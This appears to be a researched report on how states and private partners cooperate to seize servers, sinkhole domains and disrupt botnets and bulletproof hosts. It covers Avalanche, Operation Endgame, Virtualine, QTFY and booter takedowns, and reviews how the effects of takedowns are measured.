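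Supporters reply that the convention contains safeguards. The Diario Libre article emphasises that investigative powers must come with oversight, clear limits and effective remedies, and that states must meet their human rights obligations. It also argues that ordinary assistance is too slow when a suspect can delete evidence with one click. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has stressed the benefit to poorer countries, promising that none "will be left defenceless against cybercrime".

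The UN's organised crime convention already uses the same four-year threshold to define a serious crime. But it mostly covers cross-border offences by organised groups, whereas the new treaty would require help with electronic evidence of any serious crime, including one committed by a person acting alone.

The convention also lets a state refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, or if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. If officials examine each request carefully, these exceptions are a fairly good safeguard against freer countries being forced to help with repression. They do much less to protect a dissident whose data is in a country that punishes the same speech, because that country's government would not want to refuse.

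### Evidence, hardware and shutdown

The table shows what each instrument can do to a server abroad.

| Instrument | Parties and status in November 2026 | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance treaty | States that have agreed one; many in force | Obtain data; seize hardware, usually as evidence |
| Budapest Convention, preservation request | 82 members; in force | Secure data |
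| Budapest Convention, Article 31 request | 82 members; in force | Secure and obtain data |
| Second Additional Protocol | 52 signatures, 4 ratifications; not in force | Obtain data |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | 95 signatures, 3 ratifications; not in force | Secure and obtain data; seize hardware for confiscation |
| CLOUD Act agreement | United States with the United Kingdom and with Australia; in force | Obtain data, including live messages |
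| European Investigation Order | Most EU states; in force | Secure and obtain data; seize hardware as evidence |
| EU e-Evidence order | Applicable in the EU since 18 August 2026 | Secure and obtain data |
| EU freezing order | Most EU states; in force | Seize hardware for confiscation |
| Joint investigation team | The states that sign each agreement | Share evidence; members can ask their own authorities to seize hardware |

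Most of these instruments exist to secure or obtain data, and none gives one state a general right to have another stop a running service. Confiscation is the main exception to this focus on data. Prosecutors can ask for a server because criminals used it, even if they don't need it as evidence. Nearly every state has joined the UN's organised crime convention, which already provides for such requests when an organised group is involved. But the requested state only has to comply as far as its own legal system allows.

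The Budapest Convention comes close to letting one member ask another for a shutdown. Article 19 requires members to give their own authorities the power to seize computer systems and to remove data on them or make it inaccessible. Article 31 lets members ask each other to search, seize or "similarly" secure data, and to disclose it, but doesn't mention removing it or making it inaccessible. A lawyer could argue that securing data includes making it inaccessible, since the two articles use similar language. Even then, the police acting on the request would be using a power given to them by their own country's law.

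A request for evidence can sometimes also shut down a server, because police who remove the server to examine it take it offline. This is less likely with rented virtual servers, where the hosting company can copy the disk for the police and leave the service running. To be sure of a shutdown, the requesting state has to ask for one and find out whether the other country's law permits it.

Gaps in the law of the country receiving a request therefore affect foreign requests too. If another government asked the United States to act against a botnet that only flooded websites with traffic, American prosecutors probably could not get an injunction and would need a different power, such as forfeiture.

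In Operation Endgame's action week of June 2026, authorities neutralised 326 servers and 142 domains. Police, prosecutors and other agencies from Germany, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada carried out the actions, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). They coordinated the timing, but each presumably used its own country's powers to take servers offline.

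Investigators can also encourage another country to open its own case. Article 26 of the Budapest Convention allows a member to send unrequested information to another member if it might help that member start an investigation. A prosecutor with a domestic case can apply to a local court for a seizure without waiting for a foreign request. Officials in several countries told the Council of Europe committee that information sent this way had prompted domestic investigations, but many members said they rarely or never used Article 26.

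## How a joint international operation is run

A single request to seize a foreign server can take months, and taking down a large criminal network may require dozens of requests, all ready on the same day. German investigators worked for about four years before authorities took down the Avalanche network on 30 November 2016. Its operators rented their infrastructure to other criminals, who used it to spread more than 20 families of malware.

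Counts of the countries involved vary. Eurojust's *Operation Avalanche* (2017) gives 29 and Interpol's *‘Avalanche’ network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016) gives 30, while the U.S. Justice Department credited investigators and prosecutors from more than 40. The Justice Department's figure probably includes countries that helped with the investigation but took no part on the day of the takedown.

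### Mapping the network

The Avalanche case began in 2012 with two separate inquiries. The security company Symantec was studying the Ransomlock ransomware, while German police were investigating infections with Bebloh, which attacked online bank accounts. Dark Reading's *Avalanche Botnet Comes Tumbling Down In Largest-Ever Sinkholing Operation* reports that both programs targeted German speakers and shared command-and-control infrastructure. This suggested that one supplier was serving several gangs, and investigators later linked more malware to it.

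Investigators then had to work out which servers mattered. Avalanche used "double" fast flux, so the addresses of its nameservers kept changing too. Police had captured more than 130 terabytes of data, and non-profit and private partners, including a German Fraunhofer research institute, helped them analyse it and reconstruct how the servers were connected.

By 2015, authorities had acted against parts of the network, but they had not identified the people behind it or organised large-scale cooperation. The German police and prosecutors then asked Europol and Eurojust for help.

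### Avoiding clashes between investigations

Police forces in different countries can investigate the same botnet without knowing it, because each starts from victims at home. If one force seizes a server that another is secretly watching, the second loses its source of evidence and the botnet's operators learn that police have found them. Investigators call preventing such conflicts "deconfliction".

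Much of the work of running a joint operation takes place at Europol, the EU's police agency in The Hague. National forces send Europol information from their cases, and its analysts check whether the same servers, suspects or payments appear in more than one case. Forces share information through SIENA, Europol's secure messaging system. Europol also hosts the Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce, a group of cybercrime officers posted there by national police forces, including some from outside the EU. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* credits the taskforce with aligning the national investigations behind the June 2026 round of that campaign.

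Europol cannot seize a server or arrest anyone itself. Article 88 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union leaves coercive measures to national authorities, and Europol needs a member state's agreement to take part in an operation there. It can ask a state to open an investigation, but the state can decline. Eurojust's list of the authorities that carried out the June 2026 actions named seven countries and did not include Europol.

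### Getting an order in each country

Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, handles the judicial side. For Avalanche, it worked out what each country's law required and helped prosecutors draft their requests. It also had to find the right recipients for those requests, some of whom were outside its network of contacts. IberRed, a network for legal cooperation among Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries, put investigators in touch with authorities in South America.

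Two legal problems could have left gaps in the operation. The servers were in several jurisdictions, and some authorities raised concerns about sovereignty. Eurojust reports that discussions resolved the matter but doesn't explain how.

The other objection concerned "unborn" domains, which the malware would generate later and nobody had yet registered. The laws of several participating countries did not allow authorities to seize them. If the operation had left them out, the malware's operators could have registered one afterwards and regained contact with infected machines. Eurojust's cybercrime expert told the authorities that the names would be "born" by the time they acted, presumably because someone would have registered them.

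The authorities also postponed the operation, first planned for 2015, by about a year so that they could identify the perpetrators with American help. Attacks through Avalanche continued in the meantime. Acting in 2015 would have stopped some of them, but it would also have warned operators the police had not yet identified. By the action day, police had identified 16 suspected leaders from 10 countries, and a court in Verden, Germany, had issued seven arrest warrants, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *One of the World's Biggest Networks of Hijacked Computers Was Raided* (2016).

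Most of the servers went offline without a formal order. Authorities seized 39, while hosting companies took down another 221, about 85% of the total, after receiving abuse complaints. An abuse complaint is much quicker than a request for legal assistance, but it fails if the company ignores it, and it doesn't give police the server's disk. Frank Lange, the lead prosecutor, called quick cooperation "beyond the traditional means of legal assistance" essential to the operation.

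### Acting at the same hour

Suppose a botnet has command servers in Germany and Romania, and every infected machine holds both addresses. German police seize the German server on Monday, but Romanian police are not ready until Wednesday. The infected machines get no answer from the German server, so they contact the Romanian one. On Tuesday the operators rent a new server and use the Romanian one to send its address to every machine. By Wednesday the botnet no longer needs the Romanian server, and the operators have had two days to wipe disks, move their cryptocurrency and leave home.

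The risk of failure grows with the number of countries. Suppose that police in each country have a 95% chance of switching off their servers on time, and that one surviving server is enough for the operators to recover. If the chances are independent, an operation succeeds with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, in 10 countries and about 23% in 29 countries. A real operation should do better, since some countries host nothing essential and coordinators can call police in any country where a server is still online.

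One use of a command post is making those calls. The command post for the Avalanche operation was at Europol, where the German prosecutor and police sat with representatives of other countries and private partners. Shadowserver's *Avalanche* (2016) reports that the final phase there lasted three days and was followed by a public announcement at 15:00 UTC on 1 December. Shadowserver also wrote that some officials had faced "extraordinary challenges" in completing the operation, but did not describe them.

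The first round of Operation Endgame, in May 2024, was organized more elaborately. All About Security's *Largest ever operation against botnets hits dropper malware ecosystem* (2024), a reprint of Europol's announcement, reports that more than 50 coordination calls preceded it. Over 20 officers from Denmark, France, Germany and the United States worked at Europol's command post. A virtual command post connected Armenian, French, Portuguese and Ukrainian officers during searches and arrests, and five countries set up local command posts.

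Prosecutors have to be available too, because a search can turn up a server that no existing order covers. Eurojust ran a separate coordination centre in May 2024. In November 2025 it sent an expert to help with judicial requests on the spot, according to its *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025).

Some steps can happen before others. Police in Greece arrested the main suspect behind VenomRAT, a program for controlling other people's computers, on 3 November 2025, a week before the server takedowns began. Perhaps they thought he was likely to escape, or that nobody else could rebuild the network quickly. But the steps that cut operators off from a single botnet must happen together, as with Sality's peer network and its download sites.

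### The United States, Canada and Germany in March 2026

The operation against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets shows how countries divide the work. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices worldwide, mostly devices such as web cameras, video recorders and home routers. Their operators sold access to other criminals, who used the devices to flood websites and networks with traffic. Some attacks reached a record of about 30 terabits per second.

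According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the work fell out as follows:

| Country | Authorities | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Defense Criminal Investigative Service, FBI and federal prosecutors in Alaska | US-registered domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure |
| Canada | Federal, Ontario and Quebec police | Botnet administrators and infrastructure |
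| Germany | Federal Criminal Police and cybercrime prosecutors in Cologne | Botnet administrators and infrastructure |

The Defense Criminal Investigative Service, part of the Pentagon inspector general's office, took the lead in the United States. It had its own grounds to investigate because the botnets had attacked internet addresses on the Defense Department's network.

The United States, Canada and Germany acted at the same time. If American authorities had acted alone, they could have used warrants to remove the domains and servers in the United States, but the suspected administrators could have rented replacements in Canada or Germany the next day. If Canada and Germany had acted without the United States, the American servers might have kept accepting commands from customers or accomplices. The Justice Department's announcement reported no arrests.

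Taking on four botnets together also made sense because, if the authorities had removed only Kimwolf, its rivals could probably have taken over many of the devices it lost. Kimwolf had grown out of Aisuru in October 2025 and spread quickly by reaching devices behind home routers. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that other botnets then copied its methods and competed for the same vulnerable devices.

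The authorities could not fully control what the suspects knew. In late February, about three weeks before the operation, KrebsOnSecurity identified a 22-year-old Canadian as a core operator of Kimwolf, which might have prompted him to destroy evidence. KrebsOnSecurity later reported that he faces charges in both Canada and the United States. Its sources described the other main suspect as a 15-year-old living in Germany.

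### Operation Endgame from 2024 to 2026

Unlike Avalanche, which was a single operation with one main action day, Endgame is a continuing campaign in which largely the same countries act against new targets every few months. It grew out of the 2021 takedown of the Emotet botnet. Investigators kept pursuing Emotet's operators and found that they had created new botnets, according to Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024). Endgame concentrates on the malware that first gets criminals into a computer, because ransomware gangs often buy their access from the people who run that malware.

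France, Germany and the Netherlands started and led the first round. The May 2025 round targeted successors to malware that the authorities had taken down a year earlier (Eurojust, *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants*, 2025). For the latest round, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) lists nine countries, including Bulgaria, Moldova and Poland. Europol's release on that round reported no arrests (Infobae, *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas*, 2026).

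| Action days | Countries taking part | Servers | Domains | Arrests reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–29 May 2024 | 13 | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | 4 | All About Security |
| 19–22 May 2025 | 7 | Over 300 | 650 | None, but 20 arrest warrants | Eurojust |
| 10–13 November 2025 | 10 | 1,025 | 20 | 1 | Eurojust |
| 15–19 June 2026 | 8 | 326 | 142 | None | Eurojust |
| 9–11 November 2026 | 9 | 235 | 257 | None | Otto; dates from Presse Augsburg |

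The server counts are a poor measure of how much each round achieved, because a server could be a botnet's main controller or one of hundreds of cheap relays. The counts may also cover different periods. Operation Endgame's *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks* includes 102 StealC servers in the November 2026 total and describes their removal as a continuation of the June effort, so some may have been taken offline before the action days.

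The server counts show how widely a network can be spread. In November 2025, Dutch police carried out nine of the 11 searches, all in data centres, but only 83 of the 1,025 servers were in the Netherlands, according to NL Times' *Dutch police help dismantle global cybercrime network*. Germany led the November 2026 campaign, but just over 40 of the 235 servers were there.

A continuing campaign lets investigators use what they seize in one round to prepare the next. In 2024, investigators obtained a database of people who had paid to install malware through the Smokeloader botnet. They used it to trace customers, and five people were soon in detention. They also learned in the first round that one suspect had earned at least €69 million in cryptocurrency by renting out infrastructure to ransomware gangs. They monitored his transactions and obtained legal permission in advance to seize the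 money. Presse Augsburg reports that Endgame has secured or frozen more than €270 million in assets since 2024.

### Notifying victims

Authorities usually wait until the action days to notify victims, since an earlier warning could reach the operators. At that point, the authorities also have the addresses from the sinkhole and any stolen passwords they find on seized servers.

After the Avalanche takedown, Shadowserver sent sinkhole data to national computer emergency teams and network owners in free daily reports. It labelled each entry with the malware involved, so an internet provider could tell a customer what to remove.

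Endgame relies on sites such as Have I Been Pwned to let people check whether their passwords have been stolen. In November 2026 investigators found 6.4 million sets of credentials. Otto attributes these to 6.4 million victims, but Presse Augsburg reports that they came from more than 40,000 victims, an average of at most about 160 each. The lower figure is more plausible, because this kind of malware copies every password saved on a computer.

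In June 2026 the Dutch police removed malware and hidden entry points from 14,971 hacked websites, as well as notifying the owners. The sites belonged to ordinary businesses such as restaurants and garages, and had been spreading SocGholish, a program disguised as a browser update. Operation Endgame describes the clean-up as worldwide but does not explain what legal authority the police had to alter sites hosted abroad.

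### Who controls the technology

Private organisations often do the technical work that cuts off the operators. Police and prosecutors chose Avalanche as a target and obtained the orders. The Shadowserver foundation worked on the case for 18 months, helped build the sinkholes and coordinated domain registries across more than 60 top-level domains. On the action day, registries either blocked the network's domains, of which there were about 800,000, or pointed them at Shadowserver's sinkholes, so that victims' computers contacted the foundation's servers. Many of the redirected names went through the Registrar of Last Resort, a non-profit that Shadowserver had set up to hold domains used for crime.

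Companies contribute in other ways. In March 2026 the US Justice Department thanked 18 of them, including cloud providers, network operators and PayPal, for help with the investigation and operation. These companies can see traffic, customer accounts and payments that the police would otherwise have to request one by one. In the June 2026 round of Endgame, the coalition counted 468 servers and domains "actioned by law enforcement and the private sector partners". Of these, 106 belonged to SocGholish. The rest presumably belonged mostly to Amadey and StealC, which Microsoft was also targeting through its lawsuit in Florida. The published totals do not separate Microsoft's share from that of the police.

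This dependence puts victims at risk, because someone has to maintain a sinkhole for years. If it closes and its domain names lapse, criminals could register them and regain control of machines that are still infected. In 2020 Cisco, Shadowserver's largest sponsor, withdrew its support, and the foundation had to find new money and move its servers to another data centre within months.

Companies also have their own priorities. On 2 January 2026 the security firm Synthient published the weakness that Kimwolf was using to spread. KrebsOnSecurity reported that this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, though botnets that copied its methods appeared afterwards. Publishing the weakness was defensible because device makers and owners needed to know about it. But Synthient also helped with the March operation, and a disclosure like this can change a botnet's behaviour while police in several countries are still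 preparing their orders.

Police could reduce the risk by running more sinkholes themselves, as the FBI did for Kelihos. They would then need engineers who understand each new piece of malware, and the trust of registries in dozens of countries. A foreign registry might be more willing to hand domains to a non-profit than to the FBI. Shadowserver's independence from any one government is probably part of its value, but it also means that no government is responsible for keeping its sinkholes running.

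## When the host country or hosting company will not cooperate

Some hosting companies ignore the police. Some governments protect criminals who live on their territory, and others run the malicious network themselves or pay a contractor to do it. An uncooperative company is usually easier to deal with than an uncooperative government, because the company's servers may be in a country whose police will seize them.

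### Virtualine and its shell companies

Virtualine, the bulletproof host that StealC's operators used, advertised its refusal to cooperate. In September 2024 it told a user of a criminal forum that he could use its servers for any illegal activity except child abuse material and terrorism. But it tolerated child abuse material too, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). From January 2026, police in Germany, Canada and Australia, an American child-protection centre and a victim's lawyer all warned Virtualine about such material on a customer's forum. Virtualine kept the forum online and helped the customer build a second site.

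In March 2026 Virtualine began selling an "additional protection plan". If it received an official police request, it would move the customer's infrastructure to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine" and switch the server back on. Police who wrote to Virtualine would therefore be warning the suspect, and would then have to start again with a different company, perhaps in a different country.

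Investigators avoided this problem by seizing the hardware itself. Dozens of Virtualine's servers were in a data centre in Limburg, where Dutch police could seize them under Dutch law. The seizure took hundreds of virtual servers offline and gave the police data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. At the same time, the FBI and German police acted against the suspects, seized cryptocurrency and took infrastructure offline in other countries, as Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale politieactie tegen bulletproof hoster* reports. The FBI also seized Virtualine's main domain name. The customer data could lead to further cases, but it may be of limited use because most bulletproof hosts don't ask customers who they are, according to TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service*.

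The authorities announced no arrests when they seized the domain of Virtualine, a bulletproof hosting provider. Within hours, Virtualine published an open letter on a second domain, admitting that it could rebrand and build a new website in about a day. The blockchain analysis company TRM Labs warned that customers might still be able to reach the servers, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026). TRM had found that, in 2026, close to a fifth of the criminal money reaching the bulletproof hosts it tracks went to Virtualine, so even a partial disruption probably affected many gangs.

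A host can also lose its connection to other networks. Each large network on the internet has an autonomous system number, which other networks use to direct traffic to it. The security company Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their numbers in the previous 12 months. But a joint advisory by American, British and other agencies warns that a host can get a new number in two to five business days and move the same internet addresses to it. Virtualine's network may have come from such a move. In February 2026 Silent Push saw infrastructure shift from Railnet, another known bulletproof host, to a newly registered network that turned out to include Virtualine.

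Dutch police had used the same method against another host in November 2025, when they seized about 250 servers in The Hague and Zoetermeer. TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting* identifies the host as CrazyRDP, which had come up in more than 80 investigations since 2022. Again the police reported no arrests. Criminals evidently find Dutch data centres worth the risk of a raid, perhaps because connections there are fast and cheap.

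### Sanctions against hosting companies

Sanctions can cut a host off from its suppliers. They typically freeze the company's assets and make it illegal for people in the sanctioning country to provide it with money or services.

On 20 May 2025 the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, a hosting company founded two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, along with the company's Moldovan owners. The owners had reportedly learned of the sanctions about 12 days earlier, from leaked documents published in the press that named them. They used the time to transfer Stark's network to a new Dutch company, WorkTitans, according to Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026). The monitoring company GreyNoise later saw almost the same scanning and attack traffic from the new network as from the old one.

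The sanctions did give Dutch investigators a crime to pursue. In May 2026 the Dutch financial crime agency FIOD seized 800 servers and arrested two men on suspicion of making economic resources available to sanctioned entities. FIOD believes one ran the new company as a front, while the other's firm connected its servers to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (2026). Prosecutors presumably don't have to prove that either man knew about a particular cyberattack to convict them of this offence.

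The servers had stayed online for a year after the sanctions, and investigators could seize them only because they were in the Netherlands. If WorkTitans had been a Russian company with a data centre in Moscow, the EU could have banned Europeans from dealing with it, but FIOD could not have searched the data centre.

### Operators in a safe haven

Media Land, a hosting business in St Petersburg, is harder to reach. The United States and two allies sanctioned it in November 2025. In July 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three Russians connected with Media Land and a sister company, according to The Record's *US unseals indictment against alleged operators of Russian bulletproof hosting service*. Emailexpert's *US indicts the hosting layer* reports that prosecutors put the losses to American victims at more than $62 million. The State Department offered up to $10 million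 for information, including on the operators' links to foreign governments.

An indictment is only an accusation, and the trial normally has to wait until the defendant is in custody. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, so American prosecutors usually have to wait for a suspect to travel abroad. Pyotr Levashov, who ran the Kelihos botnet, was arrested when he went to Spain. An indictment also gives other police forces a reason to watch for the suspects, and may discourage companies abroad from working with them. That could matter for Media Land because, according to the allegations Paubox summarises, it also operated in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States.

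Russia has sometimes made arrests itself. In January 2022 its security service, the FSB, announced that it had detained members of the ransomware gang REvil at the request of the United States. The two governments were then holding talks about ransomware, and Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later. Russian courts later convicted several of the men, but Russia did not hand any of them over. The case shows that a safe haven can depend on politics, so Russian help is possible but hard to plan an operation around.

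Investigators can sometimes shut down a service without the cooperation of its operators or main host. LabHost was a subscription service that criminals used to create fake websites and steal passwords. Its main domain ended in .ru and led to a Russian infrastructure company, according to the Justice Department statement that Flashpoint (2024) reproduces. American courts could not compel either the .ru registry or that company. But LabHost also used four other domains, registered through NameSilo, a U.S. company. In April 2024 prosecutors obtained warrants to seize those four, and the Justice Department reported that the seizures shut the platform down. Foreign police arrested dozens of LabHost's administrators and customers in the same operation, which may also have contributed to the shutdown.

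### The part of KV-botnet that survived

A request for help is least likely to succeed when the government receiving it uses the network itself. China would be unlikely to seize servers for the FBI if its own intelligence service were a customer of the network. In these cases the United States has targeted the parts of the network outside China.

The FBI cleaned the American routers in KV-botnet, which hid the Volt Typhoon hackers' traffic, without any help from China. According to Black Lotus Labs, the research unit of the network company Lumen, the botnet had four clusters when Lumen first described it in December 2023. The two main ones were called KV, which carried the hackers' traffic, and JDY, which scanned the internet for vulnerable systems. Lumen's 2026 report finds that KV became largely defunct after the public disclosure and the American takedown, while JDY remained active:

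| | January 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Infected devices contacting JDY's command servers | About 650 | More than 1,500 |
| Types of device | Two models of Cisco router | Routers, cameras and other devices from at least seven manufacturers |

Most of the devices are again in the United States, so the FBI could presumably ask for another warrant and clean them, but that would not stop the operators from infecting more. The operators use Tor to hide when they manage JDY's command servers. They also target a wider range of devices, so they depend less on any one flaw. When a company disclosed a new vulnerability in Fortinet equipment, JDY's scans for that equipment increased immediately. Most of the addresses it scanned belonged to the US military and associated organisations.

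The security company SecurityScorecard takes a less favourable view of the takedown. It found that the botnet re-emerged with the same core infrastructure and techniques, according to SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Rebuilding Botnet*. The two companies may be describing some of the same activity, since JDY belonged to the original botnet. If so, they agree that Volt Typhoon lost one tool and kept or rebuilt another.

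### Flax Typhoon's control servers

In September 2024 the United States acted against a botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* attributes the botnet to Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing that the FBI holds responsible for the hacking known as Flax Typhoon. The company had built an online application that let customers log in and send commands to infected devices.

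With a court's permission, the FBI took over the hackers' infrastructure and used it to send commands that disabled the malware. Someone tried and failed to stop the operation by flooding the FBI's servers with traffic. The United States acted without China, but the Justice Department credits French authorities and Lumen with essential help. The department describes notifying only American owners, so it is unclear whether the commands also went to devices in other countries.

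The company stayed in business in Beijing, where American agents could not search its offices or arrest its staff. The botnet had been running for more than four years. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes a cycle in which the United States discovers and disrupts these networks and China rebuilds them. If a botnet supports years of espionage before anyone disrupts it, the government that uses it may consider it worth replacing.

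### QTFY and its American domain names

QTFY had been operating even longer when the Justice Department seized its domains in August 2026. The FBI attributes the group to a Nanjing company founded in 2018, whose customers included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. Its scanning tool, QScan, could process more than two million tasks a day. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force, reports that the group took data from over 300 organisations in May 2024. It also lists failed attempts, including one on the US Senate in March 2026.

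QScan collected its tasks from a server at one address under a QTFY domain and returned the results to another. The scanning machines were mostly rented servers outside China. QTRouter, which disguised where attacks came from, ran on special routers that had to log in at a different QTFY domain. Both tools had the domains written into them, so they stopped working when the FBI took control of those domains.

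The three seized domains ended in .xyz, .org and .com, according to CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform*. American organisations run the registries for all three, so a Chinese company working for Chinese intelligence had made its tools depend on names that an American judge could order redirected. If it had used .cn names, the registry would have been in Beijing.

The rest of the system did not depend on the domains to the same extent:

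| Part of QTFY's operation | Probable effect of the seizure |
|---|---|
| QScan | Stopped, because the scanning machines could not collect tasks |
| QTRouter | Stopped, because the routers could not log in |
| Paid proxy subscriptions | The group lost the domain of its management panel, but the subscriptions remained |
| Infected devices in more than 130 countries | Remained infected; control of some may have continued |
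| Staff, customers and stolen data in China | No direct effect |

The group could easily replace some of its infrastructure because it used paid subscriptions. Black Lotus Labs found that QTFY bought access to Fastlink, a commercial service that people in China use to get around internet censorship. QTFY's attacks then travelled alongside the ordinary traffic of thousands of paying customers. Lumen also lists another domain as a highly probable management address, beyond the three that CPO Magazine names.

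QTFY can presumably release new versions of its tools that use new domains. It had already moved QScan from one domain to another by December 2025. To bring QTRouter back, it would also have to update or replace its customers' routers, which may take longer. The seizure disabled the existing versions of the tools, but their developers remained free to write new ones.

### Military operations and TrickBot

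When a court order can't reach a network, a government may turn to its military. TrickBot was malware that stole banking passwords and later gave ransomware gangs access to the networks it infected. Before the 2020 presidential election, American officials feared ransomware could disrupt voting systems.

In October 2020 KrebsOnSecurity reported that someone had twice sent a false configuration file to computers infected with TrickBot. The file gave the address of their command server as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so a computer that accepted the file tried to connect to itself instead of to the criminals' server. Press reports soon attributed the operation to US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, and suggested that officials did not expect the effect to last. Microsoft took legal action against TrickBot's servers the same month, so the results of the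 two efforts are hard to separate.

Cyber Command did not need a search warrant to act against TrickBot, whose victims were in many countries. When the FBI later planned something similar for leftover malware in KV-botnet, it needed a judge's approval, limited its commands to routers in the United States and had to arrange to notify the owners.

Wilde and Landi accept that military and intelligence services are often the best equipped and most agile. These services can also act against a server in Russia without waiting for Russian permission. That speed is a strong argument for using them against a botnet that might interfere with an election within weeks.

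Wilde and Landi nevertheless prefer to leave most operations against criminals to the police. Police operations tend to be more open to public scrutiny than classified ones, and other governments are likely to find them less provocative. The police are also better placed to investigate what happened to victims at home. Criminal gangs may be a low priority for a military, and sending armed forces after civilians abroad could set a precedent that leads to more aggression between states. Wilde and Landi would still let the military contribute, particularly against the most serious threats.

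This argument seems strongest for ordinary criminals. It is weaker for a network like KV-botnet, where the opponent already works for a state and states have already attacked each other's systems. Even so, the United States publicly used court orders against KV-botnet, Flax Typhoon and QTFY, which gave it a legal record it could publish. But police can provoke retaliation too, as the attack on the FBI's servers during the Flax Typhoon operation shows.

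A newer alternative is to use private hackers. Uren reports that in August 2026 the Trump administration issued a memo on recruiting them against cybercriminals, but the memo did not explain how the government would choose targets. Other countries might struggle to tell such an operation from an ordinary crime.

### A dependency within reach

One state can disable a foreign network by itself only if the network cannot work without something within that state's reach. This can be a company its courts can compel, a machine on its territory, or a server its agents can take over. The FBI could seize Virtualine's main domain, but the domain mainly attracted and informed customers, and the rented servers could run without it. QTFY's domains were just as easy to seize, but losing them stopped two of its main tools.

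How long the effect lasts depends on how quickly the operators can find a replacement. Virtualine may be able to set up a new website in a day. Building a new botnet probably takes months, but vulnerable routers are plentiful, and JDY's growth suggests that a determined state will keep looking for them.

The United States has more of these dependencies within its reach than almost any other country. The registries for .com, .net and .org and many of the largest cloud companies are there, and American firms design most of the leading AI chips. Latvia could order its own registry to redirect a name ending in .lv, but it would have needed American help to seize QTFY's domains. The American operations are therefore a poor guide to what most governments could do alone.

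Operators can also learn from these cases. Glassworm read its server addresses from a public blockchain, where no registry could change them, and a Chinese group could use .cn names. An American court could still order US internet providers to block those names, as one did with foreign names in the GameOver Zeus case, but infected devices elsewhere would keep receiving instructions.

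## Measured effects of takedowns

Police announcements usually give the number of servers seized, which mostly measures how much work the police did. Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 command servers of the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets in four months, according to Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru*. The operators needed only a few hours to set up new servers after each block, so the total is high partly because the servers were easy to replace. Counting dismantled botnets isn't much better, because it gives the same weight to botnets with very different levels of activity. The US government attributed more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru but only about 1,000 to Mossad, KrebsOnSecurity reported.

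Other measures are closer to the effect on crime, though each has its own problems:

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Active infected machines | Internet addresses that contact a sinkhole | One machine can use several addresses, and several machines can share one |
| Attack volume | Decoy servers and companies that block attacks | Attacks also rise and fall with holidays, wars and elections |
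| Criminal revenue | Leaked databases and payments on public blockchains | Researchers may not know all the criminals' accounts |
| Time until return | The date when a site or botnet works again | A site can return without its customers |
| Victims cleaned | Removal records and falling sinkhole counts | A machine also disappears from the counts if its owner throws it away |

Measuring only the network that police attacked can also be misleading, because its rivals may benefit. Just after US authorities dismantled the RapperBot botnet in 2025, Lumen saw a rival botnet, Aisuru, grow from about 50,000 daily active machines to nearly 200,000 within days. The timing suggests that Aisuru took over devices RapperBot had lost, although Aisuru was already growing quickly that year.

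### Booters and the police, 2016–2019

The most careful studies concern "booters", websites that let customers flood a target with traffic for a few dollars. Many booters publish a running total of their attacks to attract customers, and researchers can check these totals against their own measurements.

In 2019 Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, examined almost three years of attacks. They used decoy servers, known as honeypots, that looked useful for "reflected" attacks. In these attacks, a booter sends small requests that appear to come from the victim, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The researchers estimated how many attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the season, then measured how far the actual number fell below that. In simplified form, their model was:

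log(expected attacks) = constant + trend + season + *b* × intervention

The intervention term is 1 during the weeks affected by a police action and 0 at other times, so the action multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^*b*. For the FBI's operation of December 2018, *b* was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.675, attacks fell by about 32%. The model found five significant falls:

| Event | Average change in attacks | Duration |
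|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing in the Mirai botnet case and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

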